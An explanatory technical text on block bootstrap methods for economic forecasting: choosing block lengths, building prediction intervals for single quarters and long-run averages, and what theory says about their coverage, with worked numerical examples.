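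Nordman and Lahiri (2014), in *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap*, give a general formula for these rates. For block length b and sample size N, the bias is proportional to 1/b for all the targets, but the variance is proportional to b^r/N, where r depends on the target. Minimizing the sum of the squared bias and the variance gives a best length proportional to N^(1/(r+2)). For a variance, r is 1, and for a one-sided distribution function, r is generally 2. A larger r makes the variance grow faster with block length, so the best length grows more slowly with the sample size.

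These rates say nothing about the constant in front of N, which depends on the series. Hall and colleagues estimate it by trial on shorter samples. Suppose a forecaster has 320 observations:

1. Choose a provisional block length and compute the bootstrap estimate from the full sample.
2. Take every run of 40 consecutive observations and compute the same estimate from each run with every candidate block length.
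3. Find the candidate whose estimates are closest, in mean squared error, to the full-sample estimate.
4. Scale it up to the full sample. For a variance, the factor is (320/40)^(1/3) = 2, so a best length of 6 in the short runs becomes 12.

The method requires only the growth rate for the target, not formulas for G and D, so it suits many more problems than the Politis and White rule. But it is less accurate where both apply. Nordman and Lahiri proved that, for a variance, its relative error shrinks at best like N^(−1/6), compared with N^(−1/3) for the Politis and White rule. No method that aims at the large-sample formula can improve on N^(−1/3), because the formula itself differs from the true best length by a relative error of that order.

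A third method, by Lahiri, Furukawa and Lee, has a rate of N^(−2/7) and also works for many targets. It measures the bias by comparing estimates from blocks of length b and 2b. If the bias is −B/b at length b, it is −B/(2b) at length 2b, so subtracting the second estimate from the first and doubling the result gives the bias at length b. To measure the variance, the method leaves out groups of neighbouring blocks and records how much the estimate changes.

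### Rules for prediction

None of these three methods targets the coverage of a future value. Even the rates for distribution functions concern the sampling error of an estimate, which matters for confidence intervals. Stashevsky's package has settings for bias and variance, for one-sided distribution functions and for two-sided distribution functions, but none for prediction.

Forecasting research has produced a few rules for choosing block length, but they are not designed for coverage either. *Construction of confidence interval for a univariate stock price signal* (2020) proposes the block length that minimizes a scaled squared distance between the means of the resampled series and the original. *Confidence Interval Construction for Multivariate time series using Long Short Term Memory* (2022) extends the idea to several series at once. This criterion is doubtful for long-run averages,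 because the interval's width comes from the spread of the resampled means. Choosing a block length that keeps those means close to the original mean can favour blocks that are too short.

*Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) sets the block length to N^(1/4), rounded down, to build confidence intervals for a model's average forecast error. For 319 quarters, this gives blocks of four quarters, however persistent the errors are.

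The ends of a prediction interval are quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the future value, so theory on quantiles is more relevant. Kuffner, Lee and Young (2017), in *Optimal hybrid block bootstrap for sample quantiles under weak dependence*, found that the sampling error of a quantile estimated from dependent data depends on the number of blocks as well as their length. They recommend making both proportional to N^(1/3), which makes the artificial series much shorter than the original. If both constants of proportionality are 1, a sample of 319 quarters gives six blocks of six quarters. When dependence dies out quickly, the error of this method shrinks almost as fast as N^(−1/3), compared with N^(−1/4) for ordinary moving blocks. But their theory covers the error in estimating a quantile of single observations, not the quantiles of a future average. *Bootstrapping Generalization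 Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017), which uses block resampling to bound forecast errors, reports that no known procedure consistently estimates the best block length for quantiles in general.

A rule for prediction would also have to account for the horizon, because only autocovariances up to lag m − 1 matter for the average of the next m quarters. With fixed blocks of 13 quarters and a horizon of four, every artificial path that starts at the beginning of a block is a single stretch of real history, so no join can weaken the dependence. With stationary blocks of expected length 11.5, the variance of a four-quarter average in the 0.7 example is 8% too low, even when the autocovariances are known exactly. For a 40-quarter average it is 19% too low, close to the limit of 20%. The trade-off between bias and noise therefore matters most when the horizon is much longer than the blocks.

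For such horizons, the automatic rule is a reasonable starting point, but *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* warns that results can be sensitive to the block length. A forecaster can check by recomputing the interval with blocks twice as long. If the interval widens substantially, the original blocks were probably too short to capture dependence that matters over the forecast period.

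## How are resampled blocks turned into a prediction interval?

The forecaster computes the target in each of thousands of artificial series and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 90% prediction interval. With 1,000 series, the true probability of a value below the reported 5th percentile varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 series, the standard deviation is 0.2 points.

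The harder step is making each artificial outcome a plausible version of the future. The blocks can come from anywhere in the sample when the target is a long-run average, but a simulation of the next quarter has to start from the current state of the economy, which requires either a model or a record of past forecast errors.

### Long-run averages from past averages

The simplest interval for a long-run average involves no resampling. Zhou, Xu and Wu proposed two versions in 2010, which Chudý and colleagues describe and adapt. The quantile method works as follows:

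1. Subtract the sample mean from every observation.
2. Average these deviations over every run of m consecutive quarters. A sample of N quarters gives N − m + 1 averages.
3. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages.
4. Add the sample mean to both.

The method assumes that the series is stationary and that the horizon is long enough for the latest observations to matter little. It needs no model or assumption about the distribution, and it allows for long memory and extreme values so frequent that the variance is infinite. It is equivalent to a moving block bootstrap in which a single block fills the whole horizon, so there are no joins between blocks to weaken the dependence between observations.

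The normal method replaces the percentiles with a formula:

1. Subtract the sample mean, as before.
2. Estimate the long-run variance by adding up the sample autocovariances to a chosen lag.
3. Divide by m, take the square root and multiply by 1.645.
4. Add the result to the sample mean and subtract it from the sample mean to get the two ends.

This method relies on the central limit theorem, so it requires short memory and a finite variance. It places no particular limit on the horizon relative to the sample size, but its accuracy depends heavily on the estimate of the long-run variance.

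### Why overlapping averages are too alike

The quantile method works well when the sample contains many non-overlapping stretches of length m, but economic samples seldom do at long horizons. With 260 observations and a horizon of m = 130, there are 131 averages, but neighbouring averages share 129 of their 130 values, and only the first and last have no values in common.

The twelve quarters of growth used earlier, which average 0.4%, show the problem on a small scale. For a horizon of six quarters there are seven averages:

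| Quarters averaged | 1–6 | 2–7 | 3–8 | 4–9 | 5–10 | 6–11 | 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth (%) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Six of the seven averages lie below the sample mean of 0.4%, because the two recession quarters each appear in six averages while the strong first and last quarters each appear in one. The averages for quarters 1–6 and 7–12 together cover the whole sample, so one must be as far above 0.4% as the other is below it. An interval built from this table could not extend below 0.00% or above 0.48%.

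Past averages deviate even less from the sample mean because each one helped determine that mean. If the data are independent and the horizon is half the sample, the variance of these deviations is only a third of that for a future average. In one of Chudý and colleagues' simulations with this horizon, the quantile method's nominal 90% intervals contained the outcome only 48% of the time.

### Resampling before averaging

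Chudý and colleagues therefore resample the series first. They call their version "kernel-boot":

1. Subtract the sample mean from every observation.
2. Choose the expected block length with the corrected Politis and White rule, and generate many artificial series of deviations with the stationary bootstrap.
3. Compute the average of the last m values in each artificial series, so that each series supplies one number.
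4. Smooth the distribution of these numbers and take its 5th and 95th percentiles.
5. Add the sample mean to both.

Resampling helps because an artificial stretch of 130 quarters can combine pieces from both halves of the sample, include the same recession twice, or leave it out. The circular wrapping also gives every quarter the same weight. In the twelve-quarter example with an expected block length of 4, the resampled six-quarter averages have a mean of 0.40% and a standard deviation of 0.29%, compared with 0.18% and 0.16% for the seven historical averages. If the resampled averages are roughly normal, the 90% interval runs from −0.07% to 0.87%.

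Resampling loses the dependence between observations where blocks join. At short horizons this loss can outweigh the benefit, because the historical averages are then numerous and contain no joins. In Chudý and colleagues' simulated short-memory series of 260 observations, resampling without smoothing narrowed the typical interval at a horizon of 20 and widened it at a horizon of 130.

The smoothing in step 4 replaces each simulated average with a small hump of probability centred on it. The hump's height is proportional to 1 − x² at x bandwidths from its centre and falls to zero at one bandwidth. The percentiles are taken from the sum of the humps. Chudý and colleagues justify this by citing theory that smoothed percentiles are more precise than raw ones. Smoothing also widens the distribution, adding h²/5 to its variance for a bandwidth of h. With thousands of artificial series, the raw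 percentiles are already precise, so the extra width probably accounts for most of the gain in coverage. The amount of extra width depends on the bandwidth, which does not measure any source of uncertainty about the economy.

Kernel-boot is non-parametric in that it specifies neither the dynamics nor the shape of the distribution. It does require stationarity and weak dependence.

### A Student-t interval without resampling

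Chudý and colleagues also adjust the normal method, using blocks to estimate the long-run variance:

1. Subtract the sample mean, cut the deviations into non-overlapping blocks of l quarters, and add up the deviations in each block.
2. Average the absolute values of these sums and divide by 0.80√l. The result estimates the square root of the long-run variance.
3. Divide by √m and multiply by the 95th percentile of a Student-t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of blocks minus one.
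4. Add the result to the sample mean and subtract it from the sample mean.

Step 2 works because a block sum is approximately normal with a variance of l times the long-run variance, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is 0.80 times its standard deviation. Step 3 uses the Student-t distribution because a variance estimated from a few blocks is noisy. With 260 observations and blocks of 20, there are 13 blocks, and the multiplier is 1.78 instead of the normal distribution's 1.645, which makes the interval 8% wider.

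The correction accounts for noise but not for the downward bias caused by short blocks. The method suits the same long-run averages as kernel-boot when extreme values are rare, and it is quick enough to use as a check on the resampled interval.

### Differencing persistent series

Block resampling breaks down for series such as interest rates, which can stay high or low for decades. Chudý and colleagues handle them by transforming the deviations from the mean before resampling and reversing the transformation afterwards:

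1. Difference the deviations. A full difference replaces each value with its change from the previous one. A half difference subtracts half the previous value, an eighth of the one before, a sixteenth of the one before that, and so on.
2. Resample the differenced series with the stationary bootstrap.
3. Undo the differencing in each artificial series, average over the horizon and take percentiles as before.

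They used full differences for interest rates and half differences for GDP growth, consumption and productivity. The choice of differencing can affect the interval more than any other step. For a stationary series, the standard deviation of an m-quarter average is roughly proportional to 1/√m, so it shrinks as the horizon grows. If the changes are resampled and added up, the average gives the first change a weight of 1, the next a weight of (m − 1)/m, and so on down to 1/m. The standard deviation of the average is √((m + 1)(2m + 1)/(6m)) times the long-run standard deviation of the changes, so it grows with the horizon. For 40 quarters, the factor is 3.7.

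For the Student-t version, Chudý and colleagues instead give a factor of √((m + 1)/2), which is 4.5 for 40 quarters. This looks like a mistake, because their formula for half differences gives 3.7 when applied to full differences. At long horizons, the printed factor makes the interval about 22% too wide.

Half differencing produces very wide intervals for growth. Using data from 1947 to 2014, Chudý and colleagues report a 90% interval of −2.97% to 6.78% a year for average growth in US GDP per person over the next ten years. The interval for the next 50 years is almost the same, −2.86% to 6.48%, because good and bad decades no longer offset each other with half differencing.

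Differencing can also move the centre of the interval. Their 67% intervals for US consumer price inflation have midpoints of −1.6% for the next 10 years, −2.1% for 25 years and −3.1% for 50 years, even though inflation was clearly positive on average over the sample. This is probably because the simulated paths start from the end of 2014, when prices were falling, and continue the sample's average change in inflation. That change was negative because inflation was much higher in 1947 than in 2014. Subtracting the average change before resampling would remove this drift. The method still needs no model of short-run dynamics, but the degree of differencing is a strong assumption about the long run.

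### Simulating the next few quarters from a fitted model

Resampled blocks are drawn without regard to the latest quarter's value, so an interval built from them alone stays centred on the mean. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.7, however, a latest value 2.8 above the mean (two standard deviations) puts the expected next value 1.96 above the mean.

The usual solution is to let a model carry the present state forward and to resample only the shocks. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, set out a residual bootstrap for ARIMA models, in which each value, after differencing if necessary, is a linear function of past values and past shocks. For an autoregression with p lags, it has five steps:

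1. Fit the model and compute its residuals. Subtract their mean and multiply them by √((N − p)/(N − 2p)), because the residuals of a fitted model tend to be smaller than the true shocks. With 60 observations and four lags, this factor is 1.04.
2. Generate an artificial history of N values from the fitted equation, drawing the residuals one at a time with replacement. Fit the model again to this history.
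3. Simulate the future with the new coefficients and newly drawn residuals, starting from the last p observed values of the real series.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Pascual and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions.
5. Take the percentiles of the simulated values at the horizon of interest.

The simulated values vary because each repetition uses new coefficients from step 2 and new shocks from step 3. In the example, the new shock adds 1 to the variance. With 200 observations, uncertainty about the coefficients adds 0.025, which widens the interval by about 1%. With 40 observations, it adds 0.125, which widens the interval by 6%.

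Earlier bootstrap methods, such as the one Thombs and Schucany published in 1990, generated every artificial history backwards from the last observed values. This is slow, and some models cannot run backwards. Pascual and colleagues noticed that only the simulated future, not the artificial histories, has to start from the observed values. Their method therefore extends to models with moving-average terms, where step 3 also holds the last few estimated shocks fixed. If the series has a unit root, the simulated changes accumulate from the latest observed level.

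The percentiles come directly from the simulated values, so skewed shocks produce an interval that extends further on one side. The standard textbook interval for these models assumes normal shocks and treats the estimated coefficients as exact.

The same simulated paths can give an interval for a long-run average if the forecaster averages each path. Chudý and colleagues do this to compare with their own intervals, using models with long memory and changing volatility. They keep the coefficients fixed to save time, because full resampling improved the results only slightly. But small errors in the coefficients matter much more at long horizons. With 200 observations, a coefficient of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. The long-run standard deviation is 2.9 for a coefficient of 0.65, 3.3 for 0.70 and 4.0 for 0.75.

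A residual bootstrap is therefore only partly non-parametric, because it estimates the distribution of the shocks from the data but takes all the dependence in the simulated paths from the model. It suits horizons of a few quarters, where the current state matters and errors in the model have had little time to accumulate.

### Resampling the residuals in blocks

Drawing residuals one at a time is correct only if they are independent. If the model leaves some dependence in the residuals, a forecaster can draw them in blocks in steps 2 and 3, so that bad shocks can follow one another in the simulated future as they did in the past.

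Resampling residuals in blocks does not fully correct for a poor model, because the blocks in step 3 still start at random dates. If shocks have been unusually large in recent quarters, the simulation still draws from both calm and turbulent periods, so the interval is too narrow for the coming quarter. If the residuals are autocorrelated, the latest residual helps to predict the next one, but a randomly chosen block does not use it.

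Adding an equation for volatility addresses the first problem. Hwang and Shin, in *Stationary Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for GARCH(p, q)*, combine such an equation with block resampling. In a GARCH model, the variance of today's return depends on recent squared returns and recent variances. Their procedure rewrites the model as a regression for squared returns, which makes it possible to estimate the coefficients by least squares. It then proceeds as follows:

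1. Fit the regression and put each date's regressors and residual in one row.
2. Resample the rows with the stationary bootstrap and estimate the coefficients again.
3. Compute a new path of volatility from the resampled squared returns and the new coefficients.
4. Simulate future returns by multiplying each simulated volatility by a standardized shock drawn singly from the original residuals.
5. Repeat many times and take percentiles, for future returns or for future volatility.

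The procedure uses blocks for the regression because the regression errors are uncorrelated but not independent, since large ones cluster in volatile periods. It uses single draws of the standardized shocks for the future because these shocks are independent if the model is right.

In Hwang and Shin's steps as printed, however, the simulated future starts from the actual last return but takes the last variance from the resampled data. In daily financial returns, yesterday's variance often has a weight of about 0.9 in today's, so this would discard most of the information about current volatility. A forecaster can avoid this by using each new set of coefficients to compute the starting variance from the actual returns.

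### Resampling outcomes with their predictors

Many forecasts of growth or inflation use dozens of predictors and algorithms that have no simple equation to simulate from. Forecasters can then resample the data and refit the whole model:

1. Put each quarter's outcome and its predictors in one row.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive rows and join them to form an artificial dataset as long as the original.
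3. Fit the model to the artificial dataset.
4. Apply the refitted model to the actual current values of the predictors to get a forecast.
5. Add a residual drawn at random.
6. Repeat many times and take the percentiles.

This method makes the interval depend on the present state through the predictors in step 4. It works with any algorithm and, unlike the residual bootstrap, does not need a correct fitted model to generate the artificial data. It suits forecasts one period ahead. Longer horizons require either a separate model for each horizon or a way to simulate the predictors.

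Step 5 is easy to leave out, but without it the result is not a prediction interval. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, estimates Singapore's GDP growth for the current quarter from about 70 variables covering 1990 to mid-2023, using models that range from penalized regressions to neural networks. For each quarter, he cuts the earlier data at dates associated with major shocks, such as the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2020, draws blocks of four quarters within each segment, and joins the segments in their original order. He then refits the model, repeating the whole process 1,000 times. The ends of the interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the refitted estimates.

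The procedure adds no residual, so the intervals reflect how much the estimate depends on the sample but not the unpredictable part of growth. They also omit uncertainty about the models' tuning settings, which stay fixed during resampling. They are closer to confidence intervals for expected growth, although Attolico calls them prediction intervals.

The difference can be large. The next table compares three constructions for the autoregression with coefficient 0.7, 200 observations and a latest value of 2.8. The calculation assumes normal shocks and centres the two model-based intervals on the true expected value.

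| Construction | Nominal 90% interval for the next quarter | Chance that it contains the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of the series, no model | −2.30 to 2.30 | 63% |
| Blocks of rows, refitted model, no residual | 1.70 to 2.22 | 20% |
| Blocks of rows, refitted model, residual added | 0.29 to 3.63 | 90% |

In a model with 70 predictors, estimation error is a larger part of the total forecast error, so leaving out the residual narrows the interval less than in this example. The interval is still too narrow, and the shortfall grows with the sample size.

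Liu and Lin (2025), in *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a block bootstrap to build both confidence intervals for the expected value and prediction intervals. Their model replaces the linear terms of an ARIMA model with flexible functions of past values and past shocks, such as polynomials. They fit it with two regressions, the second of which uses the residuals from the first. The bootstrap resamples moving or circular blocks of the data and repeats both regressions, which captures the error that the first passes to the second. The percentiles of the resulting forecasts give the confidence interval. For the prediction interval, they add a randomly drawn residual to each forecast before taking percentiles. To forecast several steps ahead, they run the refitted model forward and draw a new residual at each step.

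Liu and Lin join blocks of the original series before computing differences and lags. If the series is the level of GDP, differencing turns the jumps at the joins into very large one-quarter changes, so a forecaster should difference the series before resampling.

Even with stationary data, computing lags after joining the blocks pairs outcomes at the start of a block with lags from an unrelated period. In the example, blocks of ten reduce the average lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.70 to 0.63, so the refitted coefficients also centre on roughly 0.63. The forecast from a latest value of 2.8 then centres on 1.76 instead of 1.96. For the next quarter, this lowers the coverage of a nominal 90% interval by less than a percentage point. The forecaster can easily avoid the problem by forming the rows first, as in step 1 above, so that every outcome keeps its true lags.

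### Using past forecast errors

A forecaster can also ignore the workings of the model and look at how wrong its past forecasts were. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, study this approach, which Williams and Goodman introduced in 1971. For a forecast h quarters ahead:

1. Choose a window length w and fit the model to the first w observations.
2. Forecast the value h quarters after the window ends and record the error, which is the outcome minus the forecast.
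3. Move the window forward by one quarter and repeat until the data run out. This gives N − h − w + 1 errors.
4. Forecast from the latest window, and add the 5th and 95th percentiles of the past errors to the forecast.

With 319 quarters, a window of 120 and a horizon of four quarters, there are 196 errors. The ends of the interval come from the 10th smallest and 10th largest errors.

These errors reflect new shocks, badly estimated coefficients and a poorly chosen model. Residuals understate forecast error because the model was fitted to the same data. If the model tends to forecast too low, most of the errors are positive and the interval shifts up. Lee and Scholtes also consider a version that assumes normal errors and uses their mean and standard deviation instead of percentiles.

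The percentile version is the most non-parametric of the constructions for a single future date. The forecasts can come from any model, or partly from human judgement. Lee and Scholtes assume a stationary series. They also assume a fixed window length, because a growing window would mix errors from models fitted to short and long samples. In their experiments, the intervals were fairly robust for forecasts up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations.

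The interval's width does not respond to current conditions, because the errors come from the whole record. The errors can also carry less information than their number suggests. At a horizon of 40 quarters, the same 319 quarters give 160 errors, but their outcomes cover only four separate decades.

For long-run averages, the approach corrects a weakness of the quantile method. Suppose the forecaster predicts the average of the next m quarters with the mean of the last w quarters, and records the errors of earlier forecasts made the same way. These errors include the uncertainty in the mean, because each past average is compared with a mean calculated only from earlier quarters. However, the periods they cover still overlap heavily.

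### Forecasts for several dates

*Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, by Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012), presents a method that needs only past forecasts and outcomes. It can therefore be used when outsiders don't know how an institution made its forecasts, as with the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts. The method assumes that the distribution of the errors is stable. Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino regard this as a weaker assumption than a stable economy, because a model that changes along with the economy can still produce similar errors.

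For a single horizon, they suggest the percentiles of past errors or a Student-t interval. For the whole path over the next H quarters, they account for the correlation between errors at different horizons:

1. For each past forecast date, list the errors at horizons 1 to H.
2. Estimate the variance of the errors at each horizon and the covariance between every pair of horizons.
3. Use these to compute the Mahalanobis distance of each past list from the average list. This distance counts an error as less surprising if errors at that horizon are usually large or if it fits the usual pattern across horizons.
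4. Take the 90th percentile of these distances, or calculate it from a chi-squared distribution if the errors seem normal.
5. Include in the region every future path whose distance is below this value, and approximate the region with an upper and a lower limit at each horizon.

For two horizons with independent standard normal errors, the region is a circle with a radius of 2.15, while a separate interval at each horizon has a half-width of 1.645. For eight quarters, step 2 requires 36 variances and covariances, which is a lot to estimate from a short forecasting record. The method also assumes that the error distribution is elliptical, as the normal distribution is, so it depends more on distributional assumptions than taking percentiles at one horizon does.

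Neither Lee and Scholtes nor Jordà and colleagues need to resample the errors. Drawing errors one at a time adds nothing to an interval for a single date, because the percentiles of many random draws match those of the original errors. Drawing errors together is useful when the target combines several dates. For average growth over the next four quarters, the forecaster can pick a past forecast date at random, take its errors at all four horizons, and add their average to the average of the current forecasts.

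Drawing each horizon's error from a different date would lose the correlation between the errors. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.7, the error in the four-quarter average has a standard deviation of 0.97. Drawing the errors separately would give 0.62, so a nominal 90% interval would contain the outcome only 70% of the time. If the record contains only one-quarter-ahead errors, the forecaster can draw blocks of consecutive errors and feed them through the model, as in the residual bootstrap.

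### Intervals for accuracy scores

Researchers also apply the stationary bootstrap to measures of forecast accuracy, such as the mean squared error of a growth forecast or the share of recessions a model detects. They resample the forecasts and outcomes together in blocks, because good and bad forecasts tend to cluster, and recompute the measure each time. This gives a confidence interval for the model's average accuracy, not a prediction interval for a future value of the economy.

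Suppose a model has made 100 forecasts with independent normal errors of variance 1. A 90% confidence interval for its mean squared error is about 0.77 to 1.23, while a 90% prediction interval for the next outcome extends about 1.645 on either side of the forecast.

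## What coverage does the theory promise, and why do the intervals come out too narrow?

In theory, if the series is stationary and its dependence is weak, the coverage of a nominal 90% interval approaches 90% as the sample grows. Economic samples are far from that limit when the horizon is long, so intervals for long-run averages miss too often. This happens mainly because the estimated long-run variance is too low and because the intervals ignore the error in the sample mean at their centre.

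### Results for the sample mean

The oldest results concern the mean of the whole sample. Let ȳ be the mean of N observations, μ the true mean and ȳ* the mean of an artificial series. Künsch proved in 1989 that when the moving block bootstrap is applied to a stationary series with weak dependence, √N(ȳ* − ȳ) has almost the same distribution across resamples as √N(ȳ − μ) has across samples. Weak dependence means that values far apart in time are nearly independent. Chudý and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Gonçalves and de Jong that the same holds for the stationary bootstrap under mild conditions on the moments.

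The block length must grow without limit as the sample grows, so that the share of the dependence lost at the joins between blocks shrinks to zero. It must also grow more slowly than the sample, so that the number of blocks keeps rising. Liu and Lin use the same two conditions to justify resampling the coefficients of their nonlinear model.

Prediction needs a stricter form of stationarity than estimation does. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) explains that a constant mean, variance and set of autocovariances are generally not enough, because the interval has to cover a random value instead of a fixed parameter. If independent shocks keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but change from a normal distribution to the skewed one used earlier (one minus a standard exponential variable), the autocovariances stay the same but the 5th percentile moves from −1.64 to −2.00. The paper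 also notes that no method can guarantee coverage if the distribution is free to change over time.

### Results for long-run averages

Zhou, Xu and Wu's normal method relies on a central limit theorem that holds given the observed past. The latest value shifts the expected sum of future deviations by a limited amount, while the standard deviation of that sum grows like √m. Its influence therefore becomes negligible as m grows. Chudý and colleagues show that the theorem applies to any weighted sum of past independent shocks if the shocks have slightly more than a finite variance and the weights fall somewhat faster than 1/j for a shock j quarters ago. The theorem holds for a known mean and long-run variance, but the forecaster must estimate both.

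The quantile method, which takes percentiles of past averages, estimates the spread directly. Zhou, Xu and Wu proved that its percentiles converge to the true ones, but only if the horizon grows much more slowly than the sample. With short memory and a finite variance, m³/N must shrink to zero. The table shows how much the sample must grow under their conditions as the horizon lengthens. The heavy-tailed rows assume that the probability of a shock larger than x falls like x^(−1.5), which makes the variance infinite. The long-memory rows assume that the weight on a shock j quarters ago falls like j^(−0.8).

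| Series | The horizon must grow more slowly than | Sample growth needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory, finite variance | N^0.33 | More than 8 times |
| Short memory, heavy tails | N^0.20 | More than 32 times |
| Long memory, finite variance | N^0.18 | More than 50 times |
| Long memory, heavy tails | N^0.07 | More than 16,000 times |

For a horizon of 40 quarters, m³ is 64,000, which is 200 times the number of quarters in the US record. The condition is probably stricter than necessary. In Zhou, Xu and Wu's simulations, with 6,000 observations and a horizon of 168, m³ was 790 times N, and Chudý and colleagues report that the results supported the method. But the theorem does not guarantee coverage at decades-long horizons in quarterly data.

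The quantile theorem also does not cover kernel-boot, the version that resamples the series before averaging. Chudý and colleagues conjecture that the kernel-boot percentiles are consistent and leave the proof to future work. *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (Karmakar, Chudý and Wu, 2021) extends the theorem to nonlinear series and to forecasts with more predictors than observations, but again gives a conjecture for the bootstrap and postpones the proof.

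The conjecture is plausible. Given the data, the variance of a resampled average is close to the estimated long-run variance divided by m when the horizon is much longer than the blocks. The long-run variance estimate improves as the sample grows, whatever the horizon, so a proof might not need m³/N to shrink. Even with correct percentiles, though, the interval would still be centred on an estimated mean.

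### Validity and pertinence

For a single future value, theorists usually ask for conditional validity, which means that conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows (Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis, 2025, *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*).

This requirement is weak because an interval can ignore estimation error, which vanishes as the sample grows, and still be valid in the limit. In the earlier example with 40 observations, estimation error adds 0.125 to the shock variance, and a nominal 90% interval that ignores it has 88% coverage. Coverage falls further with more parameters or a shorter sample, but the interval still meets the definition.

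Pan and Politis (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear and nonparametric autoregressions*, therefore ask for intervals that capture both sources of error, a property known as pertinence. The estimation error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so checking for pertinence requires scaling that error up, usually by √N, and comparing its distribution with the one the bootstrap produces.

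Politis and Wu (2023) give a procedure for several steps ahead in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*:

1. Fit the model and forecast the value h quarters ahead.
2. Generate an artificial history from the fitted model and fit the model again to that history.
3. Replace the last value of the artificial history with the real latest value.
4. Simulate an outcome h quarters ahead from the original fit, and forecast it with the new fit.
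5. Record the outcome minus the forecast.
6. Repeat many times, and add the percentiles of the recorded errors to the forecast from step 1.

The bootstrap treats the original fit as the true economy and the new fit as the forecaster's estimate. Suppose the original coefficient is 0.70, the new one is 0.65 and the latest value is 2.8. The simulated outcome one quarter ahead is 1.96 plus a shock, and the forecast is 1.82, so the recorded error is 0.14 plus the shock.

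The residual bootstrap of Pascual and colleagues also includes estimation error, but it simulates the future directly from the new coefficients. Before the shock is added, the outcome in this example would be 0.14 below the original forecast instead of 0.14 above it. Estimated coefficients tend to be too low in short samples, by about 0.08 on average with 40 observations and a true coefficient of 0.7. Recording the errors offsets this bias by shifting the interval up, whereas simulating from the new coefficients shifts it further down. Politis and Wu report that Pan and Politis's form performed better in experiments.

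Politis and Wu's model lets the next value depend on the latest one through an unknown curve. Their simpler interval, which simulates the future from the fitted curve and takes percentiles, is also valid in the limit, but the pertinent interval had better coverage in finite samples. Pertinence is harder to achieve with this model because a curve fitted by local averaging flattens peaks and fills in troughs. With the usual amount of smoothing, this bias is as large as the sampling noise, so the forecaster has to remove it. Politis and Wu also obtain better coverage by resampling leave-one-out residuals. Each is the error for an observation left out of the fit, so it is not artificially small.

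*Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) covers the case where the curve has a known formula with unknown parameters. In both cases the forecaster has to simulate the intermediate shocks, because the average of a curve's values is not the curve's value at the average. Putting next quarter's forecast into the curve therefore gives the wrong forecast for the quarter after.

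*Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* does not use a model equation. Its procedure converts the series to normally distributed values, removes their correlation, resamples the result and reverses both steps, re-estimating every conversion in each resample. The paper proves that the procedure is valid for predictions one step ahead.

Faymonville and colleagues point out that conditional validity is often unattainable when a series takes only a few values. In their example, air quality has six levels, with next-day probabilities of 0.58, 0.20, 0.11, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. Some sets of levels have coverage of 91% or 98%, but none has 95%. They propose choosing the set first, estimating its probability, and using a bootstrap to build a confidence interval for that probability. The same approach would suit a forecast of whether the economy will be in recession next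 quarter.

### Coverage in the sample at hand

A valid interval can fall short of its nominal coverage in half of all samples. Zhang and Politis proved this for the residual bootstrap in a linear regression with independent errors. The interval's width depends on percentiles of the residuals, and in a large sample these are about as likely to be too close together as too far apart. The resulting error in coverage shrinks like 1/√N. The allowance for estimation error widens the interval by an amount that shrinks like 1/N, too little to compensate. When the error distribution is known, the 1/√N term is absent, which is why the textbook interval reached its nominal coverage in 68% of samples instead of 50%.

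Zhang and Politis define the "guarantee level" as the share of samples in which conditional coverage reaches the nominal level. In their simulations with normal errors and nominal 95% intervals, the residual bootstrap had a guarantee level of 24% with 100 observations, 37% with 400 and 43% with 1,600. The shortfalls became small as the sample grew. In the worst quarter of samples, coverage was at most 91.0% with 100 observations and at most 94.3% with 1,600. Resampling leave-one-out residuals raised the guarantee level to 81% with 100 observations and to 54% with 1,600.

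They also construct an interval that reaches the nominal coverage in a share of samples that the forecaster chooses, such as 90%. This interval is somewhat wider. Their proofs require independent errors and so do not carry over to block bootstraps of a dependent series, where the variation between samples is larger.

### When the horizon is a share of the sample

For a single quarter ahead, estimation error is a small addition to a large shock. For a long-run average, the two are of similar size. The interval is centred on ȳ, so its error is

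(average of the next m quarters − μ) − (ȳ − μ).

The first part has a variance of about g(0)/m, where g(0) is the long-run variance, and the second has a variance of about g(0)/N. The two parts are almost independent, because only the quarters close to the forecast date are related. The total is therefore about

(g(0)/m) × (1 + m/N).

The extra term disappears as m/N shrinks to zero, so the interval is valid in the limit. If the horizon is always half the sample, the term stays at 0.5, and an interval that omits it has a limiting coverage of 82% instead of 90%, even with the exact long-run variance.

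With independent data and m = N/2, past averages have only a third of the variance of the actual forecast error, and resampled averages have two thirds. Resampling therefore recovers half of the variance that the quantile method misses, but it still leaves out the error in estimating the mean.

This part of the problem is simple to fix. Müller and Watson derived their intervals for a horizon that grows in proportion to the sample, and their formula, as Chudý and colleagues describe it, includes the factor (m + N)/m. A user of kernel-boot could multiply the width by √(1 + m/N). Or they could generate artificial series of N + m values, subtract the mean of the first N from the mean of the last m in each, and take percentiles of the differences. The second method follows the logic of pertinent intervals, since each artificial series supplies both an outcome and an estimate.

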